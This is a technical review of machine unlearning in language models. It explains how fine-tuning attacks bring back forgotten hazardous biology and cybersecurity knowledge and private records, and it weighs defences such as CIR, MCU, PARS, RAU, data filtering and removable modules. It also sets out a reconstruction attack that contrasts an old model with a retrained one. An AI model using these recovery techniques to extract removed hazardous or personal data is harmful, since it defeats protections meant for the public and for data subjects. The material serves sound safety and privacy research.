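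Knowledge-graph embeddings allow a cleaner test. These models store facts by giving every entity and every relation, such as "was born in", its own row of numbers. A fact's score depends on only three rows, so two facts have overlapping gradients only if they share an entity or a relation. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi deleted facts with two recent methods and then trained the models on other true facts. For both methods, on every graph tested, this training brought the deleted facts back further than the same training did in a retrained model. In one experiment, it restored about as much as a method called GraphDPO had removed. The facts returned through entities they shared with the new training data, and hardly at all through shared relations.

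The same study extends the one-step calculation to a whole round of training. To first order, the recovery of a forgotten fact f is

recovery of f ≈ k_f · (K + σI)⁻¹ r

K is the matrix of dot products between the training facts' gradients, and k_f contains the dot products of those gradients with the gradient of f. The vector r contains the amount by which unlearning damaged each training fact, σ stands for the limited length of training, and I is the identity matrix.

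Recovery therefore requires both overlap and damage. If unlearning left the other facts unchanged, r would be zero, and training on them would repair nothing. Sondej and Yang attribute Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates to the same kind of damage. A retrained model has no such damage to undo, though it may still work out some deleted facts from related ones.

How well this carries over to language models depends on where the knowledge came from. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a similar theory to GA and NPO followed by ordinary fine-tuning, but only for knowledge the model acquired through fine-tuning, such as the Enron records and TOFU's fictitious authors. It excludes the WMDP material, which models learn in pretraining, when the gradients change too much for the approximation to hold.

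### Networks small enough to read

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on a task simple enough for them to read the solution from the weights. The inputs are switches, and the network must output yes if all the switches in at least one group are on. Each group, such as switches 6, 10, 11 and 15, represents one fact. Some neurons detect particular groups, and others suppress false alarms.

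The researchers erased a group with GA, Task Vector, or distillation. Distillation trains a new, randomly initialized network on the old network's answers for the other groups. They then fine-tuned each network on only the other groups, and counted the erased group as recovered if the network again detected at least 80 per cent of that group's examples within 60 epochs.

| Method | Recovered, groups with separate switches | Median epochs | Recovered, groups that share switches | Median epochs |
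|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 46% | 37 | 83% | 25 |
| Task Vector | 83% | 14 | 100% | 6 |
| Distillation | 0% | – | 6% | 59 |

The erased group came back more often, and sooner, when it shared switches with the training groups. Shared gradients would have this effect.

GA and Task Vector left the weights almost parallel to the original ones, whereas the distilled network's weights were arranged completely differently. The distilled network is the closest thing to a retrained model in this experiment, but it is an imperfect control because it may have been slow to learn another group. Even when fine-tuned on all the groups together, including the erased one, it did not reach 80 per cent within 60 epochs.

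Kodama and colleagues tested whether recovery was an accident, caused by small random weight changes disrupting a delicate erasure. They split each weight change during fine-tuning into a part along the line of the erasure and a part perpendicular to it. For the erased groups, the part along that line averaged 98 to 100 per cent of the length of the change for both GA and Task Vector.

Each of these comparisons involved only four to eight weights, so even a random change would score about 30 to 40 per cent, but the observed figures are far higher. The measure ignores sign, so weights moving further in the direction of the erasure would score just as high. However, the erased groups returned, which suggests that the weights were moving back.

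Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found the opposite effect in another small network, which compresses 16 input features into four hidden values and then reconstructs them. Two features, A and B, use the same hidden value with opposite signs. The researchers trained the network to stop reconstructing B while they held the weights that form the hidden values fixed.

Information about B was still in the network. Detection is the chance that the output is higher for an input with B than for one without it, where 0.5 means guessing. Suppression had reduced detection to 0.505, and restoring a single number in the output layer raised it to 0.815. An attacker would need an older copy of the network to know which value to restore.

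Samanta and colleagues then trained the whole network on only the other 15 outputs. B did not return, and its contribution to the hidden values shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. A linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.508. A more flexible probe could still detect B, with a score of 0.718 compared with 0.931 before suppression, so the training had weakened the information without deleting it.

B faded because it disturbed the other outputs through the four values they all shared. If B varies independently of the other features and affects their outputs in a fixed way, it adds

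σ_B² × (vᵀHv) / n

to their loss. Here σ_B² is B's variance, v is its contribution to the hidden values, H measures how strongly the other outputs react, and n is the number of outputs in the average. Training lowers this cost by shrinking v. When the researchers repeated the training with B always absent from the inputs, its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2.

The two studies may differ because their unlearning methods did different amounts of damage. Samanta and colleagues suppressed B only in its own output, so the other 15 needed no repair. Kodama and colleagues changed neurons that served several groups. This explanation fits the formula from the knowledge-graph study, but neither experiment tested it. Samanta and colleagues also caution that their result doesn't establish how language models behave.

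### Moving between the original and unlearned weights

Nobody can read a language model's weights in the same way, but researchers can test mixtures of two models. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, moved in a straight line from the original weights θ₀ to the unlearned weights θ_u:

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ₀ + t θ_u, with t rising from 0 to 1

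The mixed model could behave much like the original for much of the line and then forget sharply near the end. On MUSE, word-for-word copying of the news articles faded before knowledge of their content. An attack that retraces the erasure might therefore need to cover only a small part of the distance before the knowledge returns.

Cheng and Amiri also mixed unlearned models with retrained ones. When two models solve a task in similar ways, performance tends to change smoothly between them. On TOFU, only NPO had a smooth connection with the retrained model. But in a separate test on WMDP's cybersecurity material, fine-tuning an NPO model on general Wikipedia text quickly undid its forgetting. The two tests used different data, but together they give little reason to think a smooth connection protects against an attack.

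### How long relearning can be delayed

If fine-tuning tends to reverse unlearning, a developer might at least try to make it slow. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure slowness by training the unlearned model on the forget set and adding up how far its loss is above the minimum at each step:

delay = Σ_t [ L(θ_t) − L_min ]

They prove that

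0 ≤ delay ≤ (λ_max / λ_min) × [ L(θ_u) − L_min ]

λ_max and λ_min are the curvatures of the loss in its steepest and flattest directions, measured at the unlearned weights. The proof assumes gradient descent with a particular step size and a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys.

This limits the possible delay but doesn't guarantee any. For example, suppose two weights, x and y, are trained with a step size of 1/100 on the loss L = ½(100x² + y²), which has curvatures 100 and 1. Two unlearned models, at (x, y) = (1, 0) and (0, 10), both start with a loss of 50, so the bound is 5,000 for each.

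| Unlearned model | Loss at the start | Upper bound on the delay | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced in the steep direction | 50 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Displaced in the flat direction | 50 | 5,000 | About 2,500 |

One step completely restores the model in the upper row, while the other model loses only 1 per cent of its displacement per step. A high loss on the forget set, which GA produces easily, is therefore a poor predictor of how long the forgetting will last.

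A language model's loss isn't convex and can have directions with no curvature. When λ_min is zero, the bound is infinite and rules nothing out. Tran and Woo ran their experiments on image models. Adding GA and random noise delayed relearning in classifiers under gradient descent. But when they fine-tuned a generator with Adam, a more common training algorithm, the same additions slightly sped up relearning, reducing the delay from 538 to 517 with one unlearning method and from 530 to 507 with another.

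### Matching the explanations to the attacks

The explanations fit different experimental results, and some results need more than one of them.

| Result | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|
| Decoders on the last layers answer news questions better than the model's own output | The output layer ignores or overrides information in the hidden state |
| GA on a fifth of the Enron records silences the rest, and 50 examples restore both | Shared gradients |
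| Questions worded like the forgotten ones recover more names than questions about the same authors | Shared gradients |
| Birthdays return when unlearning has changed only the second half of the layers | The later layers stop using the information, and shared gradients make them use it again |
| Five retain-set examples restore most of an RMU model's biology score | Repair of damage to retained knowledge |
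| An RMU model withstands training on general instructions but not on four forgotten questions | Shared gradients, which are weak when the attack text doesn't set off RMU's disturbance |

Deeb and Roger's other result with random birthdays fits less well. The questions all had the same form, so their gradients should have overlapped strongly, and training on some birthdays should have revealed others. But after GA with a retain term, this training recovered almost none of the others. GA may have removed the birthdays themselves as well as the model's tendency to state them. Gradient overlap can predict how easily that tendency returns, but not whether the model still contains the correct dates.

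## Trials of unlearning methods built to resist fine-tuning

Several research groups have designed unlearning methods, each based on a particular explanation of why fine-tuning attacks succeed, so testing a method also tests its explanation. For example, if private data survives in the middle layers, changing those layers should reduce how much of it fine-tuning can recover, without reducing the model's utility.

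### Sharpness-aware training

One explanation is that unlearning leaves the weights in a precarious position, where a small change in almost any direction restores the data. Fan and colleagues responded in 2025 by applying sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to unlearning. In SAM, the developer lowers the forget loss at the worst nearby point as well as at the current weights θ:

L_SAM = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ × L_retain(θ)

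Here δ is a change to the weights, and ρ is the largest change the developer guards against.

Reisizadeh and colleagues compared NPO with and without SAM on the news articles in MUSE, then fine-tuned both models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Word-for-word copying rose from 0.3 to 41.5 with plain NPO and from 0.0 to 41.3 with SAM. Both models scored 50.1 on factual questions after the attack, and their utility was about the same. Xiao and colleagues tested attacked GA and NPO models on held-out cybersecurity questions. The models scored 57.0 and 57.1 per cent without SAM, and both scored 57.7 with it. The original model had scored 57.6.

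These results give the explanation little support. SAM protects only against weight changes up to length ρ, and ordinary fine-tuning may move the weights further than that.

### Pulling several layers back to a base model

In *PrivUn*, Chen and colleagues concluded that most methods leave private data in the middle layers, and designed representation anchoring unlearning (RAU) to reach it. RAU resembles RMU, but replaces the random target with the hidden states of a base model that never learned the private records:

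L_anchor = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ × ‖h_ℓ − h_ℓ(base)‖²

The sum runs from a chosen starting layer to the output, and α_ℓ is the weight of layer ℓ. The full loss adds a retain term. The table shows how much of the Enron data the fine-tuning attack recovered, and the normalised recovery.

| Starting layer | Known set (%) | Unknown set (%) | Normalised recovery, known set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47.80 | 47.76 | 73 |
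| 20 | 34.14 | 30.39 | 44 |
| 24 | 49.14 | 48.18 | 76 |

With RAU starting at layer 20, the model scored 27.70 on the news questions, compared with 27.35 for the original model. Damage to the model therefore doesn't explain RAU's result, though it might explain RMU's. RAU's result is a real improvement on the 54.27 per cent for GA with a fifth of the records unlearned, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the attacks in *PrivUn* differed in length.

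The result for layer 16 doesn't fit easily with the explanation that unlearning simply misses some layers. A loss that starts at layer 16 also covers every layer from 20 upwards, so it should have worked at least as well as a loss that starts at layer 20. Chen and colleagues observed that the hidden states drifted back towards the original model's in the later layers, but this doesn't explain why the loss terms for those layers failed to prevent the drift. The best starting layer may depend on how the loss balances the layers as much as on where the data is stored.

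Plain GA also did about as well, with little loss of utility, when used to unlearn half of the records. So a developer can get similar protection without directly targeting the middle layers, at least on this dataset.

RAU's main limitation is that it needs a copy of the model from before it learned the private data. A developer who added the records by fine-tuning, as in *PrivUn*, has that copy, but could also fine-tune it again without the records to get a model that never learned them. RAU would be worth using if repeating the fine-tuning cost too much. If the model learned an address in pretraining, the developer usually has no suitable earlier copy.

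### Training against decoders

Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose decoders had extracted forgotten text from hidden states, made such decoders part of the training in their own repair, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS). For each of several layers, a decoder learns to predict the forget-set text from the model's hidden states. The model then changes its hidden states to make even the best decoder fail, and the decoders learn again. If D_ℓ is the lowest loss a decoder can reach at layer ℓ, the model minimises

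L_PARS = L_NPO + α × L_RT − β × (average of D_ℓ over the chosen layers)

where L_RT is ordinary training on the retain set. Unlike the GA term, D_ℓ has a ceiling. A decoder that learns nothing from the hidden states can still predict each token according to how common it is, so pushing a private token's score ever lower should bring no further reward. In practice the decoders lag behind the model and may not find the best solution.

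| Method | Copying of news articles, before and after the attack | News questions after the attack | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3, not attacked | – | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3, then 41.5 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.0, then 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9, then 26.8 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

After the attack, the model unlearned with PARS copied about 35 per cent less than the one unlearned with SAM and scored about 10 per cent lower on news questions. The paper's text gives these reductions as 61 and 19 per cent, but its results don't support those figures. All three unlearned models had lost about a quarter of the original model's utility. This damage may have lowered every score in the table, but it doesn't explain why PARS did better than the other two methods.

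On TOFU's invented authors, PARS and plain NPO both scored 20.4 after the attack. PARS had started lower, at 13.0 compared with 18.6, so the attack undid its whole advantage. PARS preserved more knowledge of the retained authors, scoring 34.7 compared with 29.6. Drawing 64 random answers and keeping the best still gave PARS a score of 73.7, not far below the original model's 84.3.

The explanation therefore passes one test and fails another. Neither test is demanding, since both attacks lasted only 75 steps, and Reisizadeh and colleagues attacked neither the original model nor a retrained one. In the 2005 example, decoders at layer 28 recovered the year from the other models but produced only nonsense from PARS. Layer 28 was one of the four layers PARS had trained against, so a layer outside that group would have been a fairer test.

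Min-K%++, a membership test, measures how far the least likely tokens of a text fall below the model's average prediction. On the forget set, the original model scored −1.8, other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better forgetting, but a model that had never read the text would probably score much closer to the original model than to −104.6. An auditor could therefore identify the forgotten text by its abnormally low score. GA models revealed postcodes in much the same way.

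NPO alone took one or two hours to train on each benchmark, and PARS added two more. PARS also needed about 15 per cent more GPU memory for the news articles and 50 per cent more for TOFU.

### Removing shared directions before each update

Sondej and Yang argue that unlearning fails against fine-tuning because it damages features that many facts share. Their method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), therefore removes the part of each update that would change those features before applying it.

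CIR works on the layers' multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts that seem to store most factual knowledge. For one token, the change in an MLP weight matrix W is the product of two vectors:

ΔW = −η × g aᵀ

where a is the input to the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. To first order, an update made for fact A affects fact B in proportion to

(a_A · a_B) × (g_A · g_B)

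Suppose the two facts have the inputs a_A = (10, 1, 0) and a_B = (10, 0, 1), and the same g. The first number represents a general feature, such as "this is a question about a capital city", and each of the other two is specific to one fact. An ordinary update for A then affects B 99 per cent as strongly as it affects A (100/101). If the developer sets the shared number in the update to zero, leaving (0, 1, 0), the update no longer affects B, but it still affects A, about a hundredth as strongly per step as before.

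Real features don't correspond to individual entries in a vector, so CIR finds them with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them across the forget set. CIR removes the average vector and the leading directions (24 for the inputs and 36 for the gradients), and recalculates both after every epoch. The assumption is that whatever is common across many texts is irrelevant to a particular fact.

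In a small test with one fact about a capital city, Sondej and Yang compared this approach with the usual one of blocking individual weights. When they blocked individual weights, the side effects on another capital were 33 per cent as large as the intended effect. Blocking whole rows and columns of the matrix, which amounts to removing parts of a and g, reduced this to 5 per cent.

CIR needs a loss to work with. Sondej and Yang mostly use one they call MLP breaking, which pushes each MLP's output m on forget-set text until it is perpendicular to the original output m₀:

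L_MLP = E_F[ max(0, m · m₀) ] / (average squared length of m₀)

The researchers testing CIR stopped unlearning facts from Llama-3.1-8B once the model's loss on general text had risen by 0.1 per cent. They then fine-tuned the model for 100 epochs on 80 per cent of the facts and tested it on the rest. By their calculation, CIR lowered post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best earlier method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity, even though they had allowed the earlier methods to do 30 times more damage to general performance.

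Such ratios are hard to interpret when the earlier method had almost no effect. If it lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, a method that lowered it by 40 points would count as 80 times better. Xiao and colleagues, who ran similar tests with the same model, give absolute figures for accuracy after the attack, which can be compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

| Method | Cybersecurity (%) | Biology (%) | Dates of events (%) |
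|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, not attacked | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |

The models with CIR scored 64.3 to 65.3 on MMLU, compared with the original's 65.1, so damage to the model doesn't explain the large gains. MLP breaking without CIR had reduced the score to between 58.7 and 61.8. The event dates matter most here because a model can't guess them from the wording of the options. SAM helped in two of the three columns, most in cybersecurity, where it had not helped GA or NPO.

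CIR's benefit also depends on the loss used with it. With RMU instead of MLP breaking, CIR lowered accuracy after the attack from 64.3 to 37.4 per cent on the event dates, but only from 54.6 to 50.5 per cent in cybersecurity.

Sondej and Yang tested their explanation more directly by letting CIR cause up to 1 per cent damage instead of 0.1 per cent. This made the model even less likely to produce the forgotten answers before the attack, but hardly more resistant to the attack. We would expect this result if fine-tuning reverses only the forgetting that comes from damage.

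However, an attack that trains the model on other facts can miss facts that were suppressed separately. This matters more for CIR than for other methods, because CIR is designed to avoid shared changes and so could pass the test without erasing anything. The cybersecurity score before the attack is a small hint of this, since it was 20.2 per cent, below the rate for guessing. Decoders trained on the hidden states, or an audit of the least likely answers, would test CIR better than more training on other facts.

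None of these studies tested CIR on personal data, but the theory suggests how it might behave. In the three-weight model of two people's addresses, CIR would leave the shared weight unchanged and lower only the weight specific to the person being forgotten. Training on the other person's address doesn't change that specific weight. The model would still answer questions about everyone else, as a deletion request requires.

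CIR is fast, taking 1.2 to 2.2 seconds per fact on a single A100 GPU, not counting evaluation. But the developer has to write out each fact to be forgotten, and Sondej and Yang used three short sentences for each. The wording of these sentences may limit how far the forgetting spreads. When Sondej and Yang compared the updates for "The capital of France is Paris" in several languages, the German update overlapped with the English one by 54 per cent, the Russian by 16 per cent and the Portuguese by 4 per cent. These figures are for ordinary updates, and CIR's narrower ones could transfer even less. An attacker might then get an address the model was meant to forget by asking in another language.

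### Aiming at the minor directions

Xiao and colleagues offer a related explanation that concerns the hidden states. They split the outputs of each layer's MLP into principal components and measured how far each component v_k moved during unlearning and how much of the movement the attack reversed:

recovery of v_k = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h₀, v_k⟩

Unlearning shifted the outputs mostly along a few dominant directions, those along which the outputs varied most. The fine-tuning attack often reversed more than 90 per cent of the shift in these directions, and much less in the minor ones.

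Under a simplified model of training, they derive

recovery of v_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along v_k, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time an attack has reversed 95 per cent of the change in the dominant direction, it has reversed only 3 per cent in the minor one, and it would need 100 times as many steps to catch up.

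So the formula implies that the method delays relearning, but it doesn't guarantee permanent forgetting. Xiao and colleagues add that minor directions carry details specific to one text, so an attacker who trains on other texts gets no consistent signal for restoring them. This second argument wouldn't apply if the attacker had the forgotten text. It does fit private data well, since a single record barely changes the hidden states.

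Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average and the leading directions from h before calculating the loss:

P(h) = h − Σ_k ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k, with k running over the K directions to remove

For example, RMU's loss then becomes E_F[ ‖P(h) − c·u‖² ]. A developer can use MCU and CIR together because MCU changes the loss, while CIR changes the update computed from it.

On its own, MCU did little against attacks on hazardous knowledge. Adding it to RMU lowered accuracy after the attack from 54.6 to 53.9 per cent in cybersecurity and from 49.8 to 48.7 per cent in biology. These models had also lost about a quarter or more of their MMLU score. If dominant directions were the main cause of fragility, the effect would probably be larger.

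It did better when combined with CIR and MLP breaking. Methods that cause more forgetting to begin with can look more resistant, so Xiao and colleagues saved both models after every epoch and compared versions that had forgotten the same amount. These versions also had nearly the same loss on general text.

| Subject | Method | Steps | Before the attack (%) | After the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
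| Cybersecurity | CIR | 96 | 23.6 | 38.9 |
| Cybersecurity | CIR with MCU | 208 | 23.9 | 32.6 |
| Biology | CIR | 154 | 23.2 | 29.6 |
| Biology | CIR with MCU | 231 | 22.8 | 25.4 |

In cybersecurity, the attack restored about 43 per cent of the original model's accuracy above chance without MCU and 23 per cent with it. This is the fairest comparison in the study, because neither damage to the model nor a difference in initial forgetting explains the gap. However, the test sets are small, with roughly 41 of the 203 cybersecurity questions and 29 of the 144 biology questions, because the rest are used in the attack. The 6.3-point difference in cybersecurity therefore amounts to two or three questions, and the 4.2-point difference in biology to about one.

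Removing other directions instead is a better test of the explanation itself. On cybersecurity, removing the 32 leading directions gave 31.6 per cent after the attack. Removing 32 middle-ranked ones gave 36.9, and 32 random ones 37.6, about the same as removing none. The dominant directions seem to matter, at least once CIR is in place. But the method can be sensitive to how many directions the developer removes. In biology, removing only two gave 36.7 per cent, worse than CIR alone at 29.7, while removing four gave 24.3.

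SAM did better than MCU when each was added to CIR in the main cybersecurity experiment, scoring 28.5 per cent after the attack compared with 31.6 (lower is better). MCU did better in biology, at 26.4 per cent compared with 31.4, and on the event dates, at 30.9 compared with 36.9.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's MLP outputs. They describe this as a strictly stronger threat, but in cybersecurity it recovered less from the MCU model than ordinary fine-tuning did, 28.7 per cent compared with 31.6. MCU's success against it is therefore weak evidence of robustness. An attacker who has the original model also has no reason to attack the unlearned one.

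### Distilling into a fresh model

The remaining approaches don't require finding the data in trained weights. In distillation, a developer applies a standard unlearning method to a model, then trains a new model from random weights to copy its outputs. The new model copies only the outputs, so it doesn't acquire information that was stored in the old weights but didn't appear in those outputs.

Kodama and colleagues' results on small networks support this. Fine-tuning rarely brought back an erased group after distillation, though these networks may simply have learned slowly. Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that distilled language models of up to 500 million parameters also resisted attempts to restore unwanted knowledge, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026).

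Distillation keeps information out of the new model only if the first model's outputs don't reveal it, so the result depends on how the developer unlearned the first model. If the new model learned to match the probabilities of a model unlearned with gradient ascent on questions about a person, it would also copy the abnormally low probabilities that reveal the correct digits of an insurance number. The developer would have to leave such questions out of the distillation text, or first use an unlearning method that produces probabilities like those of a model retrained without the data.

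Training a new model also takes much more compute than CIR or PARS, because the new model has to learn everything the old one could do. For a large model, the second training run may take almost as long as the first. One run could cover many deletion requests, but a person requesting deletion would have to wait for it.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A model can't leak a fact, such as an address, that was never in its training data. *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on the same kind of biology knowledge as WMDP. The researchers pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them removed the unwanted documents from the training data.

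Their filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stronger version deletes all of these, 8.42 per cent of the main pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in a final phase of higher-quality text. The weaker version passes the flagged documents in that final phase to a small classifier, which classed nearly half of them as harmless. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests outside biology.

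The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, a far heavier attack than any in the unlearning studies. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal state on the unwanted topic. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as models protected by such methods. Fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

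A perfectly filtered model is equivalent to one retrained without the removed data, so a fine-tuning attack on it shows only how fast someone can teach it the subject from scratch. That is a serious concern with biology, where an attacker may be able to collect the papers. It hardly matters with private data, because an attacker must already have a person's phone number to teach it to the model.

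Filtering may also suit private data that is precise and rare, such as an address on one web page. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which earlier work had failed to filter out reliably. An address also has a format that makes it easy to find automatically, whereas a home town or an illness mentioned in passing is much harder to detect. The study included no personal data, so none of this has been tested directly.

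The filtered models could still use unwanted information in the prompt, and did well on questions they otherwise failed when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with such a passage. A chatbot with a search tool could therefore repeat an address from the web even if its developer had carefully filtered it out of the training data.

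The more basic limit is timing. Filtering has to happen before training, and most people ask for deletion after the model is finished.

### Removable modules

A developer who expects deletion requests can decide in advance where the private data will go. The public data trains the main weights θ, which the developer then freezes. Each group of private records trains its own small set of extra weights, such as an adapter:

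model weights = θ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_n

Deleting Δ₁ leaves weights that never depended on the first group's records. This meets Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal.

The guarantee holds only if the developer does not train θ or another module while Δ₁ is attached. Otherwise, the gradients depend on Δ₁, and some of its information can pass into weights that remain after Δ₁ is deleted. The method also fails entirely if a copy of the record ends up in the public data, so the developer still needs something like the *Deep Ignorance* filter to sort the documents.

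Each module also has to cover a small enough part of the private data, but a separate module for each of the millions of email addresses in the Pile would be impractical. If the data were split into 100 equal groups with one module each, one person's request would mean deleting their group's module and training a replacement on the rest of the group, about a hundredth of the private data. The model would also lose anything it could have learned by combining records from different groups.

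This design is realistic for records added by fine-tuning, as in *PrivUn*. An attack should then recover about as much as it would from the retrained model, though an experiment would still have to confirm that no information leaks between modules.

### How the repairs compare

Of the methods with attack results, only RAU was tested on real personal data. The table shows each method's scores before and after an attack, alongside the scores of the method it is meant to improve on. Scores can be compared only within a row, because different rows use different measures.

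| Repair | Data and attack | Before and after | Comparison, before and after | Utility (original model) | Personal data | Main doubt about the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM with NPO | News text, 75 steps | 0.0, then 41.3 | NPO: 0.3, then 41.5 | 42.6 (55.2) | No | There is almost no gain |
| RAU from layer 20 | Enron, 50 records | –, then 34.1% | GA: 0.5%, then 54.3% | 27.7 (27.4) | Real | GA on half of the records does as well |
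| PARS | News text, 75 steps | 0.9, then 26.8 | NPO: 0.3, then 41.5 | 41.7 (55.2) | No | Short attack on damaged models |
| PARS | TOFU, 75 steps | 13.0, then 20.4 | NPO: 18.6, then 20.4 | 34.7 (30.9) | Invented | No gain after the attack |
| CIR with MLP breaking | Cybersecurity, 80% of the facts | 20.2%, then 37.2% | MLP breaking: 27.3%, then 55.8% | 65.0 (65.1) | No | The attack may miss facts hidden separately |
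| MCU with CIR | Cybersecurity, 80% of the facts | 23.9%, then 32.6% | CIR: 23.6%, then 38.9% | General-text loss unchanged | No | The same, and few test questions |
| Distillation | Small networks, training on the other groups | Erased, then 0 to 6% recovered | GA: erased, then 46 to 83% recovered | Not comparable | No | Slow learning may look like forgetting |
| Filtering | Biology, 10,000 steps | Low, and resisted the attack | Circuit breaking: gave way much sooner | No loss outside biology | No | Small for the method, but it can't serve later requests |
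| Removable modules | No attack | – | – | – | No | Rests on the design alone |

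## What each kind of forgetting can promise in practice

How much a developer has to remove depends on what other people can do with the model. Stopping a model from giving out an address in conversation may be enough for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, but not for one that publishes them.

| Access | What has to be gone | Test that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The answer, however someone asks for it | Adversarial and repeated questioning, of a retrained model as well |
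| Token probabilities | Any trace of the answer in the probabilities | Ranking the true value among all the valid ones |
| Fine-tuning service | The data itself, unless the provider can block the attack | Training on some forgotten records through the service, then asking for others |
| Open weights | The data in the weights | All of these, with longer and more varied attacks, and a comparison of every layer with retrained models |

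### Chat access

Output-level forgetting is enough against someone who can only type questions, because they see only the model's answers. But it has to hold for every question anyone might ask, and developers usually test with plain questions.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft used four methods, including NPO and RMU, to make a small Llama model forget two of TOFU's invented authors. All four unlearned models passed the standard comparison with a retrained model. But under adversarial questioning, 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of their answers leaked forgotten details, compared with 87.5 per cent for the original model.

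These rates probably include some lucky or wrong guesses. An automated judge counted the leaks. When a person checked ten answers, two that the judge had counted as leaks were made up, and the judge had missed one real leak. The study does not report a rate for a retrained model under the same questioning. Even if that rate were 50 per cent, normalised recovery would be 61 to 91 per cent.

The standard test was also lenient because it covered only 40 questions. One method that works only through the prompt passed with a score of 0.266, above the usual pass mark of 0.05, but failed with 0.001 when there were 400 questions to forget.

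A stronger test is to ask for each fact many times and in many ways. If n independent answers contain no leak, the true leak rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Three thousand clean answers would therefore support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, an attacker who asked 1,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing the address, though perhaps without knowing which answer was right. This bound applies only to the kinds of question the tester tried.

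### Token probabilities

People who can see token probabilities learn much more from each question, as Hu and colleagues' postcode audit showed. Output-level forgetting can still be enough in this case, but only if the probabilities resemble those of a retrained model.

With random data, a tester can check this without a retrained model. If a model retains no information about a random digit, the correct digit is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth in the model's output. Over 45 digits, the average rank should be 5.5, give or take about 0.8. An average closer to first means the model still ranks the correct digits higher than chance, and one closer to tenth means unlearning has pushed them down. The tester should also check the spread of the ranks, because a method that always leaves the correct digit in the middle also gives an average near 5.5.

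A provider can make such attacks harder by showing only the few most likely tokens, which hides the abnormally unlikely ones.

### When the old model is still available

Even full retraining doesn't protect deleted data from someone who kept the old model or saved its token probabilities before the deletion. Qian and colleagues compared old and new classifiers to identify deleted X-rays. Wu, Pang and colleagues later reconstructed deleted text in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025).

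Their attack exaggerates the difference between the two models. If p is the old model's probability for a token and p′ is the retrained model's, the attacker gives the token a score of

log p′ + w (log p − log p′)

and picks the token with the highest score. With w = 1, this reproduces the old model's choice. A larger w favours tokens that became less likely when the developer removed the data. To avoid nonsense, the attacker ignores tokens that the old model considered extremely unlikely.

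Suppose the old model gives the correct token a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.40, and retraining changes these to 0.05 and 0.55. Both models rank the wrong token higher. With w = 2, the score is the logarithm of p²/p′, where p is the old model's probability and p′ is the retrained model's. The ratio p²/p′ is 1.8 for the correct token and 0.29 for the wrong one, so the attacker picks the correct token.

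The table shows how often the attack reproduced the rest of a text word for word. The attacker knew the first half of each news or biology passage, or the question in TOFU.

| Data | Model | Retrained model alone (%) | Old model alone (%) | Both models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles | Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
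| TOFU | Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

An attacker could recover almost nothing from the retrained models alone, as intended. The old model already leaked text, and the deletion made the leak worse. On invented medical records, where the attacker might know a patient's name and date of birth, exact recovery rose from 14 to 21 per cent. An attacker might recover somewhat less in practice, because Wu and colleagues chose w by checking which values recovered the most text.

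They also tried two defences. Adding unrelated data, ten times the amount they had deleted, reduced recovery only slightly. Adding random noise during retraining could bring recovery down to about the old model's level, but destroyed most of what the model had learned from the retain set.

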